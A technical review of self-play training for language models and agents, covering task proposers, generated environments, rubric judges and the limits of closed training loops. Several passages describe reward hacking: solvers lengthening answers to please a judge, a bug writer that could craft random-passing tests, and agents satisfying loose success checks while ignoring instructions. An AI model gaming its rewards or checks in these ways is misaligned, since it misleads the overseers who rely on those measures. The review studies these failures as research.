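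To measure the documents' contribution, Liu and colleagues also ran the loop without them. The average score was 40.7%, compared with 43.9% with documents. Liu and colleagues don't name the model in this comparison, but the figures fit Qwen3-4B. If that is the model, the loop raised its score by 4.9 points without documents and 8.1 with them, so the documents account for about 40% of the gain.

This estimate depends on the 40.7% overall score without documents, which may not come from a separate experiment. The Absolute Zero Reasoner and a version of SPICE with the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward formula also scored 40.7%. Their results match to the decimal on all 11 benchmarks, which is very unlikely for separate training runs. If the score without documents also comes from the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the systems being compared differ in task type and training algorithm as well as in their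 use of documents.

The choice of documents affects what the model learns. A model trained on only the mathematical documents averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning, while one trained on only the general documents averaged 44.4% and 37.0%. Whoever selects the documents therefore broadly determines which kinds of tasks the model trains on, even without writing any questions.

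### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

SPICE needs short answers that a program can compare. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends SPICE's approach to long answers, summaries, plans and other writing. It uses three copies of one model: a Challenger and a Solver, which train in turn, and a Judge, which stays frozen.

The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task. The Judge rejects the task if it has little to do with the article or refers to things too vaguely for anyone to look them up. For tasks it accepts, the Judge uses the article to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The Solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs. The Judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.

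The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's average score is 0.5. Kwan and colleagues justify this target by arguing that feedback varies most there, but the argument works only for results that are either right or wrong. Suppose the Solver gives four answers, each scored on a rubric with four criteria. If two answers meet all the criteria and two meet none, the average is 0.5 and the Solver gets a clear signal. If all four answers meet the same two criteria, the average is still 0.5 and the Challenger still gets the full reward, but the scores don't distinguish one answer from another.

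Kwan and colleagues also give a condition for the Solver to have something to learn from the article:

hidden-rubric gap = H(rubric | task) − H(rubric | task, article) > 0

H measures uncertainty. If four rubrics seem equally likely to someone who has seen only the task, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the article then settles which rubric applies, the gap is also 2 bits. A request to describe the benefits of exercise would lead to much the same rubric whatever the article contained, so its gap would be close to zero. A positive gap shows that the rubric depends on the article, but not that its criteria are sensible, because a rubric that requires an irrelevant date from the article would also have a positive gap.

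The next table compares SCOPE with ordinary reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated prompts, most with rubrics from stronger models. The same frozen Judge scored the answers in both methods. The figures are average percentages over eight open-ended benchmarks and seven sets of short factual questions.

| Starting model | Open-ended, before → after SCOPE | Open-ended, curated prompts | Short questions, before → after SCOPE | Short questions, curated prompts |
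|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 → 34.8 | 33.4 | 45.9 → 59.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 → 43.1 | 41.5 | 54.0 → 61.8 | 60.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 → 38.5 | 39.0 | 40.0 → 49.2 | 48.6 |

SCOPE trained models only on open-ended tasks, so their gain of up to 13.8 points on short questions is evidence of transfer. Part of the gain came from learning to use the search tool over several turns, which the models did in the first of three rounds. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.5 of its 13.8 points in that round and 7.3 afterwards. Separate models from OpenAI graded the benchmark answers, so the results don't depend on the Judge's scores.

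The loop needed safeguards to keep the Challenger and Solver from gaming the Judge. When Kwan and colleagues removed its checks on new tasks, the Challenger drifted toward generic tasks, and Qwen3-8B's open-ended score fell to 37.4%, slightly below its starting point. When they removed a penalty for long answers, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers because the Judge tended to prefer them, and the score fell to 32.8%.

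Writing the rubric was harder than applying it. With an 8B model writing the rubrics, changing the grader's size from 4B to 32B moved the average score by only 0.7 points. With an 8B grader, replacing the 8B rubric writer with a 4B model lowered the score by 2.8 points, while replacing it with a 32B model added only 0.5. The smallest model often left out the article's specific facts, so almost any answer on the topic could meet its criteria. The larger models' rubrics required particular dates, amounts and names. A developer with a small model may therefore gain more from a better rubric writer than from a better grader.

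### Bugs in real software

A repository holds a software project's code and its history. Unlike an article, it contains something the solver can run. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B model at Meta to insert bugs into real repositories and repair them. Their method, SSR, gives the model a working copy of each project but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

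1. In the bug-writing role, the model explores the project and works out how to run its tests.
2. It breaks the code by deleting parts of it or by undoing old changes from the project's history. It then weakens some tests so that they miss the bug.
3. A program checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code and that enough of them fail on the broken code. It also checks that every changed file contributes to the failure.
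4. In the repair role, the model sees the broken project and the parts of the tests that were missing, which specify the behaviour it has to restore. It makes eight attempts.
5. The system restores the original tests and runs them, so editing a test can't earn a reward. A failed repair can become a new bug for another round.

An invalid bug earns −1. A valid one earns −0.8 if all repair attempts succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the measured solve rate. For valid bugs, this is the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favours the same true solve rate of about 26%. But a reward based only on whether the bug was valid worked almost as well, perhaps because the model can learn little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number.

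After 150 training steps, the model had gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. In a separate run, Wei and colleagues trained the model on the same repositories with human-written problem descriptions and ready-made tests. SSR scored higher than that run throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which SSR's training had not included.

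SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, in *SWE-bench Verified*. These faults affect both SSR and the run on human-written tasks, so SSR's lead over that run is more reliable evidence than the size of its gain. The audit did not cover SWE-Bench Pro, where SSR was also ahead.

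People contributed more to SSR than its short list of inputs suggests. The projects' own developers wrote the tests, and the model only has to find them and work out how to run them. The instructions for writing bugs also matter. When told only to write bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the repair role learned least. The best results came from a mixture of deleting code and undoing past changes, and the second method reuses human programmers' past fixes.

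Wei and colleagues also explain why they want the training loop to include real code as well as an interpreter. In theory, a capable enough bug writer can get its highest reward while teaching nothing. It could write a test that passes at random one time in four, regardless of the quality of the repair. Running the test twice wouldn't catch this, because the test could calculate its result from the text of the repair. The result would then vary unpredictably between repairs but stay the same for any one repair. More simply, the bug writer could keep to one kind of problem that it can always make harder, such as multiplying ever longer numbers.

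Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on a large, varied body of real material and keeping the bug writer close to its original instructions. In their thought experiment, a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn everything about Python without gaining the knowledge in real software projects.

### Questions for search agents

A search agent answers questions by looking things up over several steps. The proposer and the solver can both use the search engine, so the proposer's advantage is information about which documents lead to the answer.

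In Lu, Wen and colleagues' *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts from which to build a question. The solver first tries to answer the question using the proposer's search results, and the system discards the question if the solver fails. Otherwise, the solver has to find the answer again through its own searches, and the proposer gets a higher reward the more often the solver fails.

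The proposer can still generate questions that are easy with its source documents in view but unanswerable without them. Given five biographies, for example, it can generate the question "Who was born earliest?" Lu and colleagues therefore mix unrelated documents into the check. With four unrelated documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 60.0% on general questions and 41.6% on questions that combine several facts, compared with 49.5% and 36.7% without any check. With seven, the score on questions that combine several facts fell to 35.9%.

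Across all seven benchmarks, training raised that model's average from 41.5% to 49.5%. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2%. The gain was smaller for Search-R1, which had already trained on human-written search questions and rose from 53.9% to 55.7%.

Lu and colleagues took the starting answers from public training sets, although they describe the method as needing no supervision. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) removes this input by letting the proposer search freely and choose both question and answer. Training the proposer also takes less compute. Standard GRPO would need 20 rollouts, four to write versions of each question and four attempts at each version. Dr. Zero uses six, one to write a question and five for the solver to attempt it, and compares the question's reward with those of other questions that need the same number of steps.

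Starting from the same models, Dr. Zero scored nearly as well as Search-R1, averaging 32.6% against 32.7% at 3B and 37.2% against 38.4% at 7B. These scores are not comparable with those from Lu and colleagues, whose evaluation gave Search-R1 much higher scores. At 3B, Dr. Zero did better than Search-R1 on all three sets of single-fact questions but worse on all four sets of questions that require combining several facts.

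Yue and colleagues acknowledge that grounding reduces wrong or ambiguous answers but does not eliminate them. *SearchMaster* (2026) adds that the solver's success rate is a coarse guide for the proposer, because it does not measure whether a question needed more than a shallow lookup.

### A robot that practises without resets

In robot training, much of the human work is putting objects back after each attempt. *Autonomous Functional Play with Correspondence-Driven Trajectory Warping* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by choosing tasks that leave objects where another task can start. After the robot has put a toy pineapple on the shelf, it can practise moving the pineapple to the table, and from there into a bowl. Even after a failed attempt, the robot can usually try some other task.

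The system, called Tether, starts with ten human demonstrations of each task. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, uses an image of the scene to plan a sequence of tasks that leads to one with few successes so far. The robot adapts a demonstration to the new positions of the objects. For example, if the pineapple is 10 cm further to the right than in the demonstration but the bowl has not moved, the robot shifts the start of the path by 10 cm, the middle by 5 cm and the end not at all. The vision-language model then compares images from before and after the attempt to determine whether it succeeded.

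In 26 hours, the robot produced more than 1,000 successful recordings. People intervened five times, for about a minute in total. Liang and colleagues report that they intervened in 0.26% of attempts, which implies about 1,900 attempts and a success rate of a little over half. New policies trained to imitate the successful recordings did about as well as policies trained on human demonstrations.

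This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, and it needs a reliable judge of success because the robot learns to copy any failure that is mistaken for a success. Liang and colleagues report that their judge was nearly perfect, but they tested it under favourable conditions, with several cameras and little hidden from view. Tether widens the range of situations in which the robot practises, but it chooses only from a list of tasks that people wrote.

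### Whether a corpus counts as human data

The methods differ in what they take from outside and in what they leave to people.

| Method | What enters from outside | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Passages and the facts in them | The mix of documents, the question formats and the target difficulty |
| SCOPE | Wikipedia articles and search results | Four types of task, the checks on new tasks and the length limits |
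| SSR | Code, developers' tests, project history and the results of running programs | The repositories, the ways of writing bugs and their minimum size |
| Search Self-play | Answers from existing training sets, and search results | The set of answers and the rules for rejecting questions |
| Dr. Zero | Search results | The searchable collection and the rule that every step needs evidence |
| Tether | Demonstrations, physical outcomes and another model's verdicts | The tasks, the objects and the cameras |

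A corpus of human writing is human data in any ordinary sense, because people wrote the articles, checked the facts and chose which subjects to cover. Kwan and colleagues nevertheless call SCOPE, SPICE and Dr. Zero "data-free". Yue and colleagues use the phrase "without Training Data" in their subtitle, but in the text they claim only that they use no curated questions and answers, and they treat the searchable documents as part of the environment. The defence of such labels is that nobody writes, selects or labels the individual tasks.

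The defence is correct that SPICE saves human labour. At five minutes per question, a person would need about 1,700 hours to write one question for each of SPICE's 20,000 documents, and would have to write more once the model had learned to answer those. SPICE can keep generating harder questions from the same documents.

Results from training on documents do not show that a model learns without human knowledge, because the documents supply information throughout training, as the target problems do in Self-Guided Self-Play. So none of these systems is a closed loop. Silver and Sutton's objection to human data also applies to a corpus of documents, but running a program or moving an object can produce a result that nobody has written down.

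The starting models were probably pretrained on Wikipedia and many similar web pages, so the documents may mainly restore details the models had learned imperfectly rather than add new information. A developer could test this by running the same loop on documents written before and after the end of pretraining. If the older documents worked just as well, the benefit would come mostly from giving the proposer a text that the solver can't see, rather than from facts that are new to both.

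## Generating the environments as well as the tasks

If a simulated online shop has no tool for issuing refunds and its payments never fail, an agent trained there will never practise issuing a refund or handling a failed payment, however many tasks a proposer writes. New tasks can't fill these gaps because they change D in the training objective, and the gaps are in M.

Engineers can fill such gaps by hand, but this is expensive. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on environments. The alternative is to generate them, which requires a way to favour environments that are possible, instructive and true to what they simulate.

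### A designer and two learners

Automatically generating environments predates language-model agents. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, start from an environment with some settings left open, such as a grid in which the start, the goal and the obstacles can go anywhere, and let an algorithm choose the settings. Random choices rarely produce a maze, because scattered blocks seldom line up into walls. An adversary rewarded for the learner's failures tends to produce impossible environments, because the surest way to make the learner fail is to wall off the goal.

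Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner. The designer places the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time, and both learners try the maze several times. Regret is the gap between what the first learner achieved and what was achievable, and the second learner's best attempt stands in for the latter:

regret = best score of the second learner − average score of the first learner

The designer and the second learner both receive the regret as their reward, and the first learner receives the negative of the regret. Three invented mazes show the effect.

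| Maze | Second learner | First learner | Regret | Reward for a pure adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Already mastered | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.9 |

PAIRED's designer gets more reward for the useful maze than for the impossible one, which a pure adversary would choose. Once the first learner also scores 0.9 there, the regret falls to zero and the designer has to find a new maze. If the score includes a bonus for speed, the designer gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the first learner fails, because the second learner finishes it quickly. The difficulty therefore tends to rise in small steps.

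PAIRED needs a second learner that outperforms the first in some environments. If both learners fail a solvable maze, its regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues prove that the first learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret when the designer and the second learner jointly respond as well as they can and no player can gain by changing its strategy, but training is not guaranteed to reach that point.

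They tested the trained learners on mazes made by a person. On Labyrinth, one of these mazes, PAIRED's learner reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after training against a pure adversary and none after training on random layouts. On another, it succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs. People still fixed the grid, the possible moves and the meaning of success, so the designer could put walls anywhere but could not add new kinds of object, such as a door that needs a key.

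### When estimated regret is wrong

Several later methods drop the second learner and estimate regret from the first learner's predictions. One estimate is the highest return the learner has ever had on a layout minus the return it now predicts, averaged over the steps of the attempt. If the learner solves a layout every time, for a return of 1, but predicts only 0.4, the estimate is 0.6 even though the true regret is 0.

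Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two such estimates on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot that navigates by laser range-finder. The one just described correlated slightly with the learner's success rate, p, but not with the learnability measure p(1 − p). The other correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but was so noisy that many mastered layouts scored as highly as useful ones. Much of the training therefore went to layouts the robot could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the learner predicts its returns badly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

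Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, measures the solve rate p directly. With its default settings, it tries the policy on 5,000 random layouts and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). It then trains on an equal mix of these and new random layouts, and refreshes the collection every 50 updates. To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues tested each policy on 10,000 random solvable layouts, then reran it on the ones where it did worst. Their method did best on these worst cases in all four test domains. In the single-robot domain, it had no clear advantage on the average layout, where all the methods did about equally well.

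These results are evidence against the estimates of regret, but not against regret itself. On solvable layouts, the failure rate is close to true regret, and when the researchers had the algorithm train on the solvable layouts with the highest failure rate, it did as well as their own method. They did not test PAIRED's comparison between two learners. Their method suits only tasks with a clear pass or fail in environments without randomness, and it needs random sampling to produce valid environments reasonably often. Random sampling works for mazes, but a random string of characters is almost never a working program, so environments written as code need a generator that can already program.

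### Open-ended generation

Another line of research aims for an endless supply of new challenges rather than good performance on a known range. POET (the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, 2019) evolves a population of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, together with policies for crossing them. It also tries policies from one course on others, since a skill learned on one may solve another. Dennis and colleagues object that POET spends much of its computation testing every agent on new courses, then discards many of those courses based on a hand-set reward threshold. The courses can vary only in features that people made adjustable.

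OMNI-EPIC (2024) removes that limit by having a language model write each environment as a program. An environment can then include a door that needs a key, or anything else a program can simulate. Another model judges whether a new environment is interesting enough to keep, which puts part of the human choice into that model. Because it does not learn during the process, its standard of what is interesting stays fixed however far the agents progress.

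### Databases, tools and success checks

For an agent that uses tools, a generated environment usually consists of a database, functions that read or change it, and code that checks the result. In the online shop, the database lists orders, a refund function changes an order's status, and the code checks whether the right order is marked as refunded.

*Agent World Model* (2026) produced 1,000 environments of this kind. According to Liu and colleagues, it generates each one in five stages: the scenario, the tasks, the database, the tool interface and the verification. The similarly named *Agent-World* (2026) uses one model, GPT-OSS-120B, to find material for environments and to write the tasks, code and scoring criteria. It collected 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools from the web. The same model also looks for the agent's weaknesses so that the next tasks can target them. Before reinforcement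 learning, the agent imitates 40,000 recorded attempts by a version of another model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, so part of its skill comes from that model. In both systems, the generator's weights stay fixed while the agent learns.

EvoEnv (2026) also trains the generator. One model writes Python programs that produce problems and score answers, then practises on those problems. Its reward for writing a program depends on whether the program passes validation, how novel it is, and how close the solve rate is to 30%. Each problem ends after one answer, so the model's actions never change the environment. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight benchmarks from 72.4% to 74.8%.

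### How SPADE writes and scores an environment

SPADE trains one model both to write environments that respond over many steps and to act in them. In its main experiments, the environments are text games. One cycle works as follows:

1. As designer, the model reads a sampled document and some earlier games that proved useful, and writes a new game in Python. One function sets up the game, and another takes an action and returns the new situation, a reward and whether the game is over.
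2. A program starts the game and tries a few actions. If the game crashes, the designer gets up to five attempts to produce a working one.
3. The model reads the game's code and writes a hint, which may describe a strategy but must not reveal the answer.
4. As agent, it plays the game 64 times without the hint over four training steps, and 16 times with it.
5. Both roles train, the agent on its results without the hint and the designer on a reward for the game.

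The hint replaces PAIRED's second learner, so regret is the agent's average return with the hint minus its average return without it. Regret should be near zero for impossible games, which stay impossible with a hint, and for games the agent has mastered, where it doesn't need one. In one logged game, about probing a fibre, the hint raised the average return from 0 to 1.

Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward, however. The other 60% depends on difficulty, with full marks if the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time without the hint. Suppose a game pays 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The published settings then imply roughly these rewards:

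| Wins without hint | Wins with hint | Difficulty part | Regret part | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The game with the largest possible regret scores lower than an even game in which the hint makes no difference. This makes sense for training because an agent that never wins without the hint may get no signal, but it makes SPADE weaker evidence for using regret than its description suggests. With the 4B and 8B models, measured regret was negative for long stretches because hints sometimes misled the agent, yet both models improved. Liu and colleagues did not test the difficulty part alone, so the hints' contribution is unknown.

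### How many environments fail

Of the game programs, 84.9% ran exactly as the designer wrote them, and removing a stray formatting mark raised this to 90.3%. Another 7.4% failed because of the same mistake with curly brackets, which the system repairs automatically. About 2% had other faults.

A program that runs can still be a bad game. A language model that reviewed the games judged that 97% to 98% were well posed, but that only 90% to 93% had an answer that could be checked objectively. The share of games that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% early in training to 31% at the end.

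Tool-use environments go through two further checks. The first runs every success condition on the starting state and rejects the environment if a condition always causes an error. In the second, a language model looks for conditions that the agent cannot meet, that already hold at the start, or that depend on information the agent cannot find.

### What transfers to outside benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, and on four sets of hard puzzles. None of these tests appeared in training. The first two columns below show the published scores, in percent, averaged within each group.

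| Training | Mathematics, science and code | Puzzles | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 38.3 | 50.2 |
| 400 environments that people engineered | 59.8 | 46.3 | 53.0 |
| Games the same model wrote before training | 62.4 | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| Games GPT-5.5 wrote before training | 62.4 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
| SPADE, designer without training or earlier games | 59.5 | 21.5 | 40.5 |
| SPADE without documents | 63.3 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
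| SPADE with two skill categories instead of six | 62.1 | 45.4 | 53.7 |
| SPADE | 65.1 | 51.5 | 58.3 |

SPADE gained 13 points on puzzles, which most resemble its games, and 3 points on the other group of benchmarks, where science and code improved by 4 to 5 points and competition mathematics by about 1. Liu and colleagues chose the SPADE versions by their average score on these same benchmarks, so the differences between versions are more reliable than the absolute scores.

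The comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that adapting to the agent can matter more than having a stronger designer. But the GPT-5.5 games were also made without the memory of earlier games, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. The run that ended below the untrained model lacked both designer training and memory, so it is impossible to tell which omission caused the poor result.

Without documents, the designer soon began to repeat itself. During one stretch of training, it wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing only the layout and minor rules. The effective number of distinct games per 100 sampled fell from 68 to 4.

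The number of skill categories matters almost as much as the documents. There are six categories, including spatial reasoning and causal inference, and using only two of them removed more than half of the overall gain. People chose the categories, the documents, the target difficulty and the long prompts that list known faults to avoid, so human choices shape even a designer that can write any program.

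In separate runs, SPADE wrote tool-use environments. The 30B model's scores rose on three tests of multi-step tool use: from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0% to 54.7% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and from 49.0% to 52.6% on τ²-bench. The prompt called for the same general kind of task as these benchmarks, but the designer was given none of their questions. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on fixed environments for these runs, so the gains do not show that adaptation helped.

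SPADE's scores can be compared only loosely with those published for other systems. At 8 billion parameters, *Agent World Model* reports 45.0% on the BFCL tasks and 34.4% on τ²-bench, while SPADE reached 41.8% and 29.5%. But the systems had different training budgets, and *Agent World Model* used a corrected version of τ²-bench with one part in an easier format. SPADE's results therefore don't show that a designer that learns is better for tool use than a large collection of environments written in advance.

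### Worlds that a model simulates

An environment can also be a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens after each action. Li and colleagues divide generated environments into symbolic ones, which follow explicit rules such as code, and neural ones, which can show the agent images, text or internal numerical states. Code is more reliable, but a neural model can produce situations that nobody programmed.

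Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) is an agent built on its Gemini language model that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. Some of these are ordinary video games, and others come from Genie 3, a world model that generates a scene and updates it as the agent moves. One model sets the tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. Liu and colleagues report that SIMA 2 learned new skills in worlds it had not seen before, including some from Genie 3. People no longer have to write each task or build each scene, but they still choose the models and decide how they work together. If the task, world and scoring models learned from similar data, they may also share mistakes that a conventional game engine would expose.

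For text-based agents, DreamGym (2025) trains a language model on recorded attempts in existing environments, then uses it to simulate new ones. This reduces the need for slow or expensive interactions with the original, human-built environments. Simia (2025) has a language model invent the tools' responses, so the agent trains without running any real tool code. Models trained this way scored between 36% and 59% on two of τ²-bench's three domains. Some of the simulator's knowledge of real tools evidently carries over, although these scores alone do not measure how much the training added.

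### How errors reach the policy

Generating environments adds a source of error beyond incorrect rewards, because an environment can simulate the consequences of an action incorrectly. Yang and colleagues list environment errors among the risks of reducing human supervision, and argue that generated environments must preserve the behaviour and consequences of the setting they imitate. SPADE's published examples show how difficult that is to check.

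In a game from the first training step, a grandfather and grandchild co-own a car, and the grandchild wants to make sure of keeping it. The player can win in two moves. Asking the grandfather to transfer the title records the transfer as complete, regardless of what is in his will, and checking the title then earns the full reward. The program runs and has a clear result, but it rewards the policy for acting as if asking for the transfer were enough to complete it, without any paperwork.

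The success check can also require less than the instruction does. In a generated banking environment, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the code checks only whether the invoice has been paid. An agent that uses the savings account gets the same reward, so training gives it no reason to follow the instruction about which account to use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that validation misses this kind of fault.

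In another example, from near the end of training, a user asks for all new high-priority support tickets, and the code checks that there are exactly two. Searching doesn't change the tickets, so the condition must already be true before the agent acts, and almost any tool call completes the step. The prompt forbids such conditions, and one of the validation checks is supposed to catch them.

Some faults could increase the designer's reward. Suppose a user asks for an appointment "next week", but the code accepts only dates after the 22nd, which the agent cannot know. The hint writer can see the code and might mention the cut-off. The agent would then do well with the hint and badly without it, just as it would on a useful challenge. SPADE's theory assumes that the agent can learn to do without hints whatever it can do with them, which excludes this case. PAIRED would not create this false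 regret, because its second learner has no access to hidden information.

Errors are also harder to reproduce in a learned world model. A developer can test a faulty refund function and repair it once, but a language model that simulates a shop may confirm a refund, later show the order as unpaid, and then behave correctly on the next run. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on how closely it matches the real setting. Where a real system exists, a developer can run the same sequences of actions in both the real system and the simulation and compare the responses, including those to failed payments and invalid requests. This comparison can reveal errors that the policy would otherwise learn as facts.

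## What a closed loop can and cannot add: the arguments

Checking a simulated shop against a real one brings outside information into training. A closed loop receives none after it starts. People disagree about whether such a loop can widen what a model does, partly because "widen" has at least four meanings. Take a model that trains itself to prove theorems:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| More kinds of task | It begins to pose problems in geometry as well as algebra |
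| More outputs within reach of sampling | It finds a proof within 100 attempts that it would not have found in a million |
| Better answers | It proves a theorem in nine attempts out of ten instead of two |
| New facts | It learns the result of an experiment that nothing in its training data mentioned |

A loop can achieve one of these without the others, and can even gain one while losing another. Training might make a model find the usual proof of a theorem more reliably but leave it unable to find an unusual one. An argument that a loop cannot add new facts may not show that it cannot improve answers.

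### Schaul's three conditions

The most optimistic account is *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), by a researcher at Google DeepMind. Schaul imagines a system with no inputs or outputs. An agent inside the system changes over time, and an observer outside it measures the agent's performance. The observer's measurements can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside it, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul calls the process self-improvement if the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from and its performance rises. He calls it Socratic learning when the agent both reads and writes language.

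He gives three conditions for this to work:

- Feedback: the reward inside the system has to agree with what the observer wants, and keep agreeing as the agent changes. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that earns a low reward, but it can't correct the reward.
- Coverage: the agent has to keep producing experience across everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee this. A critic may rank a sound proof above a flawed one every time, yet the agent may never write the sound one.
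- Scale: the system needs enough computing power and memory.

Schaul treats scale as a temporary obstacle if computing power keeps growing exponentially. He regards feedback and coverage as the lasting limits because more computing power does not remove them. Yang and colleagues describe how the feedback condition can fail in practice. The policy, the task generator and the evaluator may adapt to one another, so that performance stalls or declines when measured by independent criteria.

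Schaul argues that no current way of training language models provides feedback good enough for Socratic learning. Predicting the next token ties the model to real text, but it matches what users want only loosely and gives no guidance beyond that text. Human preferences match what people want but have to come from outside the loop. A reward model trained on those preferences can run inside the loop, but the policy can learn to exploit it.

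To address this, Schaul proposes having the agent play many language games, each with rules for an exchange and a score for every player. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game, such as a negotiation, than for language as a whole. Another critic would decide which games to keep, and could wait to see what the agent learned from them. This makes the feedback problem easier but doesn't remove it, and Schaul acknowledges that inventing and choosing games has no well-defined feedback. His essay is a position paper with no experiments, and its claim of nearly unlimited improvement depends on conditions that he says nobody yet knows how to meet.

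The essay's main example is an agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The system contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty store of lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent earns a reward for each new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also write and reuse lemmas, which may allow it to prove more statements, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

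Schaul defines a closed system broadly. He counts his mathematics example as closed because the proof checker's rules are there from the start, although a proof checker is a form of external grounding. A loop with a fixed, sound checker has far better prospects than one in which the model also judges its own proofs. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, so his example mainly illustrates coverage.

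### Reinforcing what the policy samples

One objection to closed loops is that their coverage is limited. Training can't reward a proof that never appears in the model's rollouts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Invisible Leash* that current training with checked answers mostly keeps a model close to what it could already solve.

In the strict sense, training doesn't need to add any outputs. The last step of a language model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could in principle write any finite text from the start. What can change is which texts a realistic number of samples would find. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then n attempts include at least one success with this probability:

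1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Even 8,192 failures in a row don't prove that a model can't solve a question, because its success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 (at 95% confidence). Any claim that a model "can't" solve something therefore applies only to some number of attempts.

Wu and colleagues calculate what an ideal update would do to one question when the reward is right or wrong and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. If the model starts with a probability c of being correct, the update gives:

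new probability = e^β × c ÷ (1 − c + e^β × c)

A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. With c = 0.01 and e^β = 99, the probability of a correct answer rises from 1% to 50%. The update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same number, here 50. Suppose a standard proof accounted for nearly all of the original 1%, and an unusual proof had a probability of one in a billion. The update raises the standard proof's probability to almost 50% and the unusual one's to one in 20 million, so the model is still very unlikely to produce the unusual proof.

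Actual training can do worse than this ideal because it works from samples. A group of 16 rollouts will almost never contain the unusual proof, so the update favours the standard one and can make all other proofs less likely. In Wu and colleagues' tests, covered in the next section, more questions became unsolvable for the model than became solvable, even as single attempts became more accurate.

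The objection is strong for a fixed set of questions but weaker for a loop that changes its tasks. The formula treats each question separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on one problem can therefore raise the probability of an answer that the model has never sampled on another. In a small example from He and colleagues, a model trained on six problems began to solve two others. The objection limits what direct practice on a problem can do, but leaves open how far a model could get by practising on easier problems.

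### Sharpening and hidden knowledge

Without a checker, the model has to supply the reward from its own judgements. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why this should help, given that the model can't create information it doesn't have. They explain that a model contains hidden knowledge, meaning answers it would rate highly but rarely produces.

Suppose, for example, that a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely token at each step will start with A and produce one of the 6% answers instead of the 36% answer.

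A program can compare every possible answer when answers are two tokens long, but not when they are hundreds of tokens long. Huang and colleagues show that finding a model's most likely answer is computationally intractable in the worst case. Calculating the probability of an existing answer is easy, and sharpening uses this difference. The model writes several answers, a program keeps the one the model assigns the highest probability, and the model trains on the answers kept. It then produces such answers more often on the first attempt. In tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the likeliest of 50 answers often beat choosing the likeliest token at each step. Training on the picked answers also improved performance on the model-task combinations that Huang and colleagues tried.

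How much sampling this takes depends on the starting model. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 ÷ (starting probability of the model's most likely answer)

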